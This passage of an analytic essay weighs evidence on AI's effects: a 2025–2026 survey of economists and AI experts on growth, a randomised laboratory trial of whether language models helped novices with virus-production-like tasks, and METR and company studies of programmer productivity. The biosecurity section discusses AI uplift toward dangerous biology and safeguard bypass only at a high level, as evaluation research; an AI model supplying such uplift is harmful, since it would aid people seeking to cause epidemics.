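At 10 times a year, 9% per point would be enough. But in a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Even a twofold gain over 16 points works out to about 4% per point, which is too little for any row of the table.

AI research could also accelerate without much effect on the rest of the economy. AI might become extremely good at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, but improve much less at tasks like managing a hospital. The acceleration could also be brief. If a model depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them, the model can never become more than twice as efficient.

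### A survey of economists and AI experts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, that asked the same questions of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The AI experts worked for AI companies or on AI policy. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of invited experts completed it.

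Respondents gave probabilities to three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

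The three scenarios describe what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as a person, not how widely people would use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Their combined 61% for moderate or rapid progress was almost the same as the AI experts' 62%. The public gave 59% and the superforecasters 55%.

Each pair of figures in the table below gives the group's median forecast overall, followed by its median forecast if progress is rapid. Growth is the yearly average for the US economy. The labour force is the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

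| Group | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Labour force, 2030 | Labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61.0% / 59.1% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62.0% / 60.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

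Economists expect economic growth of 2.0% a year up to 2030 if AI progress is slow. If progress is rapid, they expect the labour force to shrink considerably by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI. Most of the rest reflects an ageing population.

The economists are more optimistic than Acemoglu was. They expect total factor productivity to grow by 1.2% a year up to 2030, about 0.2 percentage points faster than recently, whereas he calculated that AI would add 0.07 percentage points a year. No group's median forecast comes close to explosive growth. Even if AI progress is rapid, the median AI expert sees only a 10% chance that economic growth in the late 2040s will exceed 9.3% a year. That rate is less than a third of Davidson's 30% a year.

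### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

In 2025 Cunningham argued that people who expect large economic effects and people who expect small ones differ mainly in how fast they think AI will improve. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," he wrote. Karger and his co-authors tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If Y is the growth rate and S is the scenario,

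Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

The first term is the average spread of outcomes within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the average outcomes of different scenarios. They then divided each term into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement between them. For economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, the shares were:

| | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
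|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in economists' growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. They disagree almost entirely about what the economy would do in a given scenario, not about which scenario will happen.

A rougher calculation supports this. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. According to their median forecasts, rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth by 2030, so raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% would raise an overall forecast by only about 0.13 points. The middle half of the overall forecasts spanned one point, from 2.0% to 3.0%.

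The method understates disagreement about AI. Respondents gave full ranges only for their overall forecasts and for the rapid scenario, so Karger and his co-authors had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. As a result, the method counts disagreement over which of those two is more likely as disagreement about economics. The middle half of economists put the chance of slow progress between 16.8% and 60%. At their median growth forecasts, that difference amounts to about 0.26 points, which is noticeable but only a quarter of the range. Karger and his co-authors also acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different systems when they read the same description.

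The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, which is a bigger problem for the 2050 forecasts. Two people who both assume rapid progress until 2030 can still disagree about the next 20 years. Someone who thinks r is well above 1 would expect far more capable AI by 2050 than someone who thinks it is 0.7. This may explain part of the gap between the AI experts' 5.3% and the economists' 3.5%. The gap is only 0.4 points for growth up to 2030, when the scenario specifies what AI can do. Cunningham could therefore still be right about the long run.

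### The economists' reasons

In their written explanations, economists most often mentioned slow diffusion, the time a new technology takes to spread and become useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, says they pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Even if progress is rapid, the economists expect people to use generative AI in only 24.2% of working hours in 2030, compared with about 3% in 2024. Some evidence supports the economists. Cunningham and his co-authors cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

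The best reply is that AI in the rapid scenario could do much of the planning and programming that a firm needs to adopt it, whereas earlier technologies could not help with their own adoption. Electric motors, for example, could not redesign the factories that used them. An AI company can also use a new model in its own research immediately. But a hospital or a bank may be slow to adopt AI for reasons that have little to do with programming, such as regulation, so this reply is stronger for AI research than for GDP.

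Economists also expect bottlenecks, because power plants, chip factories and data centres take years to build and some industries will still depend on human labour. On the other hand, more capable AI brings in more money to pay for more chips, and the rapid scenario includes robots that could do much of the work in factories. But money doesn't remove every obstacle. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

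The economists' most puzzling forecast is that total factor productivity will grow by only 2.5% a year in the late 2040s even if AI can do years of research in days by 2030. That could be right if laboratory experiments, safety approvals and construction remain bottlenecks. But Karger and his co-authors suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the charts of past growth, which the survey displayed prominently.

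Some economists relied on the precedent that no developed country has ever sustained growth of 10% a year or more. The best reply is Davidson's theory that growth has been steady since extra output stopped producing extra workers. AI might change that condition, in which case the past 150 years would be a poor guide. But Davidson's evidence comes from farming societies, and it applies to an economy of machines only if AI can replace nearly all human labour.

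Finally, economists mentioned ageing, trade wars, climate change and political instability. These are good reasons to expect low growth, but they apply to the slow scenario too, so they do little to explain why the economists think rapid progress would add only 1.3 percentage points to the slow scenario's growth rate by 2030.

### Which forecasts can be scored, and when

Respondents also estimated the chance that the United States would adopt each of six policies by the end of 2026, and these will be the first forecasts that can be checked. The economists' median estimates ranged from under 1% for a universal basic income to 15% for a huge federal AI programme. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help.

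Official figures for growth in 2025–2029 and for the labour force at the start of 2030 will be available during 2030. The growth figure will hardly show which group forecasts best, because all four medians are 2.4% or 2.5%. The groups differ more in what they expect if progress is rapid, but nobody can score those forecasts unless rapid progress happens, and the economists think there's an 86% chance it won't. Nobody can score the forecasts for the late 2040s until about 2050.

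Acemoglu's ten-year forecast ends in 2034, but statisticians will not be able to observe how much of any change in productivity came from AI, and an effect of 0.07% a year would be hard to separate from the effects of other causes. Davidson asks whether annual growth will pass 30% by 2100, so his question will stay open until then unless growth passes 30% sooner.

Cunningham and his co-authors propose a quicker test of their 15% threshold. Whenever an AI company finishes a new model, it could give the model to a randomly chosen group of its researchers while the others keep the old one, and then compare how much research each group gets done.

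## Biology: benchmark scores against a laboratory trial with novices

Biosecurity researchers have already run an experiment much like the one Cunningham and his co-authors propose for AI companies, but with novices in a biology laboratory instead of AI researchers. It tested whether a language model could help an untrained person do the work needed to make a virus. Until 2025, most of the evidence on this came from written tests, and models improved on them so quickly that their scores were no longer reassuring.

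### Why written tests were no longer enough

AI companies used biology benchmarks mainly to rule out danger, because a model that knew less than a biologist probably could not turn a beginner into one. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, explains that this reasoning no longer applied once models began to beat experts in early 2025. A high score is weaker evidence of danger than a low score was of safety, because a person still has to do the laboratory work.

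The best-known of these benchmarks is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, and about three dozen leading experts took parts of it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that virologists answering questions in their own specialties got 22.1% right, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 43.8%.

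Troubleshooting is closer to practical work than textbook biology is, so the result worried people. But experts wrote the questions in technical language. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter or what to ask.

### Knowledge that people cannot write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot fully put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins found an example in the early 1970s, when he studied physicists trying to build a new type of laser. The design had been published, but none of them got a laser to work from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

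Collins later distinguished several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some of it is unwritten only because nobody realised a reader would need it, or because somebody wanted to keep it secret. An adviser who answers questions could supply much of that. Bodily skills such as riding a bicycle are harder to pass on, because people don't learn them from a description.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar view by recording an oral history of the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says it is a mistake to conclude that such weapons are easy to make just because anyone can buy the technology. An article from the University of Cambridge notes that scholars have written about tacit knowledge in weapons production for decades, but others have often overlooked it. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera calls this knowledge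 the missing factor in assessments of AI and biological risk.

Collins's finding may not transfer from lasers to biology, or from journal articles to chatbots. Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer questions and examine a photograph of a failed experiment. Novices can now also watch videos of a procedure, which the physicists Collins studied could not do.

### What a high score was supposed to mean

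In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters, how various AI capabilities would change the risk of an epidemic. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

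The second figure is a conditional forecast, a probability that assumes some other event occurs. Respondents estimated the probability for 2028, assuming that AI reached this level by early 2026. The median respondent expected AI to take until after 2030 to reach it. The institute and SecureBio then gave the test to teams of virologists and found that o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025.

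The forecasts were at least consistent with one another. If p is the probability that AI reaches the level by early 2026, then

overall risk = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × (risk if it does not).

An overall risk of 0.3% therefore requires p to be 20% or less, which is consistent with a group that expected the result after 2030. The figures are medians, so the calculation need not hold for any individual respondent. Someone who held these views and then learned of o3's result should have raised their estimate of the risk to about 1.5%.

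It is not clear that people did so. Some months after o3's result, the institute surveyed a panel of 77 people, and their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. The panels differed, which may explain the result. The experts in the first survey had also thought precautions would help a great deal. They put the risk at only 0.4% even if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, provided that AI companies prevented users from bypassing their safeguards and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. People may also have decided, once a model had passed the test, that passing it meant less than they had supposed.

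### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

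Participants worked for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and, at the start, four hours of training in how to use language models, but no other teaching. They had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use. The tasks resembled the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was harmless. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

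To succeed on the main measure, a participant had to complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
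| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the one for growing cells comes close (P = 0.059). The group with AI was ahead on four of the five tasks, and on 21 of the 22 steps into which Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks.

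Hong and colleagues then used a Bayesian model to pool the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less trust than a preregistered one, though other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

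The main result is weaker evidence against uplift than it sounds, because so few people succeeded. In the internet group 6.6% succeeded, and doubling the odds of success would raise that to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting such an effect, which leaves a 64% chance of missing it. If AI made no difference, the chance of a non-significant result would be about 95%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.64 / 0.95, or about 0.67. A forecaster who had thought "AI doubles the odds" and "AI does nothing" equally likely should lower the first from 50% to about 40%. For a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the same calculation lowers the probability from 50% to 22%.

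The trial also doesn't fully match what Polanyi and Collins would lead us to expect. Growing cells requires careful handling and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, skills that people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI seems to have helped most with this task. It helped least with assembling DNA, much of which is planning on a computer. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, so videos may convey part of what Collins's physicists learned in person.

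### What forecasters had expected

The same panel of 77 forecast the result before it was known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe it as 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These were the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks:

| Group | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
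|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet group was reasonable, since at that rate the chance of five or fewer successes is about 9%. The forecast of 27% for the AI group was much worse, since at that rate the chance of four or fewer successes is about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that chance is only about 0.4%.

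Parry and colleagues say that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, but the statistical evidence for this ranking is weak. When they compared the virologists with everyone else, the p-values were 0.065 for the AI group and 0.179 for the internet group. When they compared the superforecasters with all the domain experts, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727, respectively. None of these is below the usual threshold of 0.05. When they repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples, which leaves a fair chance that a second panel would rank them differently.

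There is slightly better evidence that the virologists did badly. Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the top 15 were 10 superforecasters and 5 biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the top 15 would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time. But Parry and colleagues call the cut-off of 15 arbitrary and tried others before choosing it.

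Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The panelists had some good reasons for changing their risk estimates so little despite their surprise. The question covered accidental laboratory leaks as well as attacks, and a trial with novices has little bearing on leaks from professional laboratories. A trained biologist might also benefit more from AI than a novice does. The panelists did treat such trials as relevant, though. Their median risk estimate rose to 0.7% when Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

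### Did the experts err in opposite directions?

Experts expected AI to take at least five more years to do what it could do on the written test within months, but in the laboratory they expected AI to help much more than it did. Raising all their forecasts to correct for the first error would have made their forecasts for the trial even less accurate.

Like the experts, the generalists in the first survey expected the virology result much too late, and the superforecasters in the second expected too much from AI, though less so than the others. The two panels may have had few members in common, so the opposite errors do not show that any one person went from underestimating AI to overestimating it. The second panel could also have known about o3's score, and some of its members may have given it too much weight.

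The virologists made a different mistake by expecting 30% of novices to succeed without any AI, more than four times the actual rate. But they expected AI to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, compared with 2.0 for the superforecasters. The Bayesian model's estimate for the core tasks is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. By that measure, the virologists' forecast of AI's relative effect was the closest of the three in the table. However, the interval includes all three forecasts, and a ratio of two medians is not the same as a median ratio.

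The virologists mainly overestimated beginners. Tacit knowledge would explain this well, because people who no longer notice what they know underestimate how much a beginner has to learn. Active Site made a similar error when planning the trial. After consulting experts and running a pilot, the team sized the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With a better estimate, the team might have made the trial large enough to settle the question.

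### What the trial cannot show about newer models

Everyone in the trial used models from 2025, mostly from the first half of the year. Whether 2026 models would help novices more depends partly on why the participants failed. Better advice could help a lot if the advice they got was wrong, but it will not help much if the problem was poor manual technique.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and RAND that supports the second explanation. The analysis draws on the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials, a step that can be done entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so nearly all the failures seemed to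 have happened at the bench.

According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and 4 more used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had started with such a plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the group that had only the internet.

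This is probably too generous, because the people who ended up with a good plan may also have been better in the laboratory. SecureBio, which wrote the virology test, also has an interest in showing that a model's knowledge matters. But the notebooks show that many people failed before their manual skill was tested. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

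Even a better model helps only if its knowledge reaches the user. According to Hindustan Times, novices with AI scored 28% on the virology test, while o3 scored 43.8% without a human and the newest models scored between 55% and 61% by themselves. The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which only ten people, none with a scientific background, took the written and multiple-choice tests. Across eight sets of tasks on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, so AI clearly helped them, but less than the models' own scores would suggest. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hindustan Times that a user who needs a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad.

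The laboratory trial shows signs of the same problem. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Four hours of training may not be enough, and people will probably use these systems better as they gain experience.

As of early November 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Hindustan Times reported in May that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up for later in the year. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small exercise in which novices used either the company's new model, Beam, or a rival model, Kimi K3, to write plans for laboratory work. Nobody carried out the plans, the result was not statistically significant, and the company's own laboratory trials were at an early stage.

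After learning the 2025 result, the forecasting panel predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis. A repetition of the same size could hardly test the 2026 forecast, because 7% of 77 people is about five, and four succeeded in 2025.

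### What a planner loses with only one measure

A safety planner who had only benchmark scores in mid-2025 would have known that o3 scored twice as high as virologists did in their own specialties. She could easily have expected large uplift for novices, as the forecasting panel did, and might have spent money on restricting access when it would have done more good elsewhere. She also would not have known how often novices succeed without AI, a rate that people had argued about for years and that she would need in order to interpret any later result.

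Anyone relying on the trial alone would be out of date. Four leading models came out while it was running, and a team of four had spent more than a year setting it up. A benchmark can test a new model within days. The trial also left out parts of the problem, such as obtaining equipment and materials, and included no experts. Anthropic has found that biologists with doctorates work faster and write better plans with its models, though Hindustan Times reports that every one of those plans contained a critical error.

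A laboratory trial can cost less than a benchmark. Righetti puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. He proposes running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks for each new model in between, so that planners can learn how well benchmark scores predict results in the laboratory. Companies would prepare safeguards without waiting for a trial to show that they need them.

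This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after releasing a model. Once people have downloaded a model, the company cannot take the copies back, so a trial that finds large uplift six months later comes too late. For such a release, the planner has to decide from benchmark scores and a trial of older models, and she cannot tell from a single trial how much uplift a higher score will bring.

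## Programmers' productivity: forecasts against a field experiment

Measuring experienced programmers' productivity is another way to check benchmark scores against what people achieve with AI. It also matters directly to AI forecasts, because faster programming could speed up AI research. By 2025, AI systems did well on programming benchmarks, and most programmers who used them said they saved time. METR, the research organisation that surveyed technical workers, decided to measure the saving.

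### What a field experiment adds

Benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained problems that a computer can mark, but professional programmers usually have to fit their changes into a large existing program and satisfy the colleagues who review them. Self-reports cover real work, but a programmer who says that AI halved her working time has to guess how long the work would have taken without it. Companies can count lines of code instead, but AI may write longer code that does the same job.

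A field experiment is a randomised controlled trial of people's ordinary work. Without random assignment, programmers would probably use AI for the tasks that suit it, so comparing work done with and without AI would partly measure differences between the tasks.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, cite two earlier randomised trials that used artificial tasks and found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. In the trial that found 56%, programmers wrote a very basic web server, and language models had probably seen a lot of similar code in training. Other randomised trials studied real work but relied on counts such as the number of completed tasks, which can rise simply because programmers split their work into smaller pieces.

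### The 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 tasks of their own choosing, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. They described each task and estimated how long it would take, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

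Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). The table compares this result with what people had expected, for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Change with AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% shorter | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 80 |
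| Measured result | 19% longer | 119 |

The trial is fairly weak evidence that AI slowed these developers down, because the interval almost reaches zero. It is much stronger evidence against the forecasts, which all lie far outside the interval.

The experts had read a detailed description of the trial, and an accurate guess could earn them $50 or more. Economists' forecasts were no more accurate than those of machine-learning experts. AI researchers corrected the forecasts by running an experiment with a method from medicine and economics.

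The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they misjudged how AI affected those times, even after months of using it.

Becker and colleagues looked at 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked the tacit knowledge that long-standing contributors have about how a project works.

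Most of these conditions are absent when someone starts a small new program, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising their results to such work or to later models.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

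METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

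This is selection bias, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI reduces eight of them to 9.5 hours and the other two to 2 hours. With AI, all ten would take

8 × 9.5 + 2 × 2 = 80 hours

instead of 100, a saving of 20%. If she keeps the last two out of the trial, the remaining eight take 76 hours instead of 80, and the measured saving is 5%. A fair coin cannot correct this, because it assigns only the tasks she submits.

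More generally, if w is the share of working time missing from the trial (counted as hours without AI), a is the measured saving and b is the saving on the missing work, then

true saving = (1 − w) × a + w × b.

METR measured a 4% time saving for new developers. If AI saved 80% on the work missing from the experiment, the true saving would be about 19% with 20% of the work missing, and about 34% with 40% missing. For AI to halve the total time, about 60% of the work would have to be missing. METR thinks that only a minority of developers and tasks dropped out, which would limit the bias, but a few very long tasks could account for a large share of the hours.

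The trial had other problems too. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long a task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much more.

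### Evidence from company data

Researchers can avoid the problem of refusal by studying records of past work, but in that work nobody assigned the AI tools at random.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, the sets of changes developers submit for inclusion in the main program. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

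Some of that increase may have had other causes. He and colleagues therefore compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because productive developers may use AI more. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows over time.

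More pull requests also meant more work for reviewers. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. AI took over much of the reviewing. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, but some defects may take longer to appear. The company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

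Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied whether AI increases the amount of software released as well as the amount of code written, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because by 2026 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. Developers who had adopted every type of tool, including agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the versions meant for users. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps did not.

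Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified model with one step and equal weights, if AI multiplies the amount of code by x and human effort stays the same, finished output is multiplied by

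(0.5x⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3).

Output rises by 24% with x = 2.8, and would rise by only 26% with unlimited code. The same kind of bottleneck makes some economists doubt forecasts of explosive growth.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton's study of more than 700 companies supports the same conclusion. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, companies produced 30% more lines of code after introducing AI agents, but their rate of completing planned tasks and features did not change significantly. Pull requests took 49% longer to get through review.

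Counting lines can therefore exaggerate progress, in part because developers may write more code per task when they can use AI. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, they are now about √8 ≈ 2.8 times as productive. But in METR's first trial, in 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code for tasks on which they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is inflated to the same degree, the real increase is about 4.4 times, and the same calculation makes researchers about 2.1 times as productive. The 1.8 estimate is uncertain because it comes from ten developers and has an interval from 1.22 to 2.57.

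Kwa's square root also assumes an elasticity of substitution between code and other work well above 0.25, a value he thinks is implausibly low for Anthropic. Even at 0.3, an eightfold increase would require AI to make coding over 100 times faster and researchers to spend under 4% of their time on it. Kwa's best guess is a productivity gain of about 2.5 times, though some of his colleagues disagree.

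### METR's later measurements

The gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported to METR (2026) were in the value of their work. When METR asked the same 349 people about speed, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them even though they matter little. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

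METR published two more studies in November 2026. For one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that share very uncertain. METR compared one company before and after a date, with no control group, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

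Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates very little weight. They don't directly contradict the 1.9 figure, because a company's progress also depends on computing power and on how well people's work fits together. But a forecaster who put 12 into a model of AI progress instead of 1.9 would get a very different date.

The other study, METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the problem of refusal because everyone could use AI. METR randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and eight hours to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since METR chose the task, nobody could withhold the tasks that suited AI best. But one task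 cannot represent a researcher's job, and without a group working without AI, the pilot could only measure how much better one model was than the other.

### How quickly the evidence aged

METR published the first trial in July 2025, started a replacement in August, and by February 2026 believed that the effect had probably changed. For the returning developers, the best estimate of AI's effect on task time went from a 19% increase to an 18% decrease in about a year. The two intervals overlap slightly, so the change is not certain, but the 19% figure is no longer a good estimate of AI's effect on programmers. A forecaster using that figure in July 2025 to predict 2026 should have set q, the probability that a finding transfers, well below 1.

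Other findings from the trial have held up better. Becker and colleagues thought that AI helped less in large, old projects, and a study by He and colleagues found the same pattern with newer tools. Developers who started using AI produced about 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. A forecaster can still expect a bank with decades of old software to gain less than a start-up.

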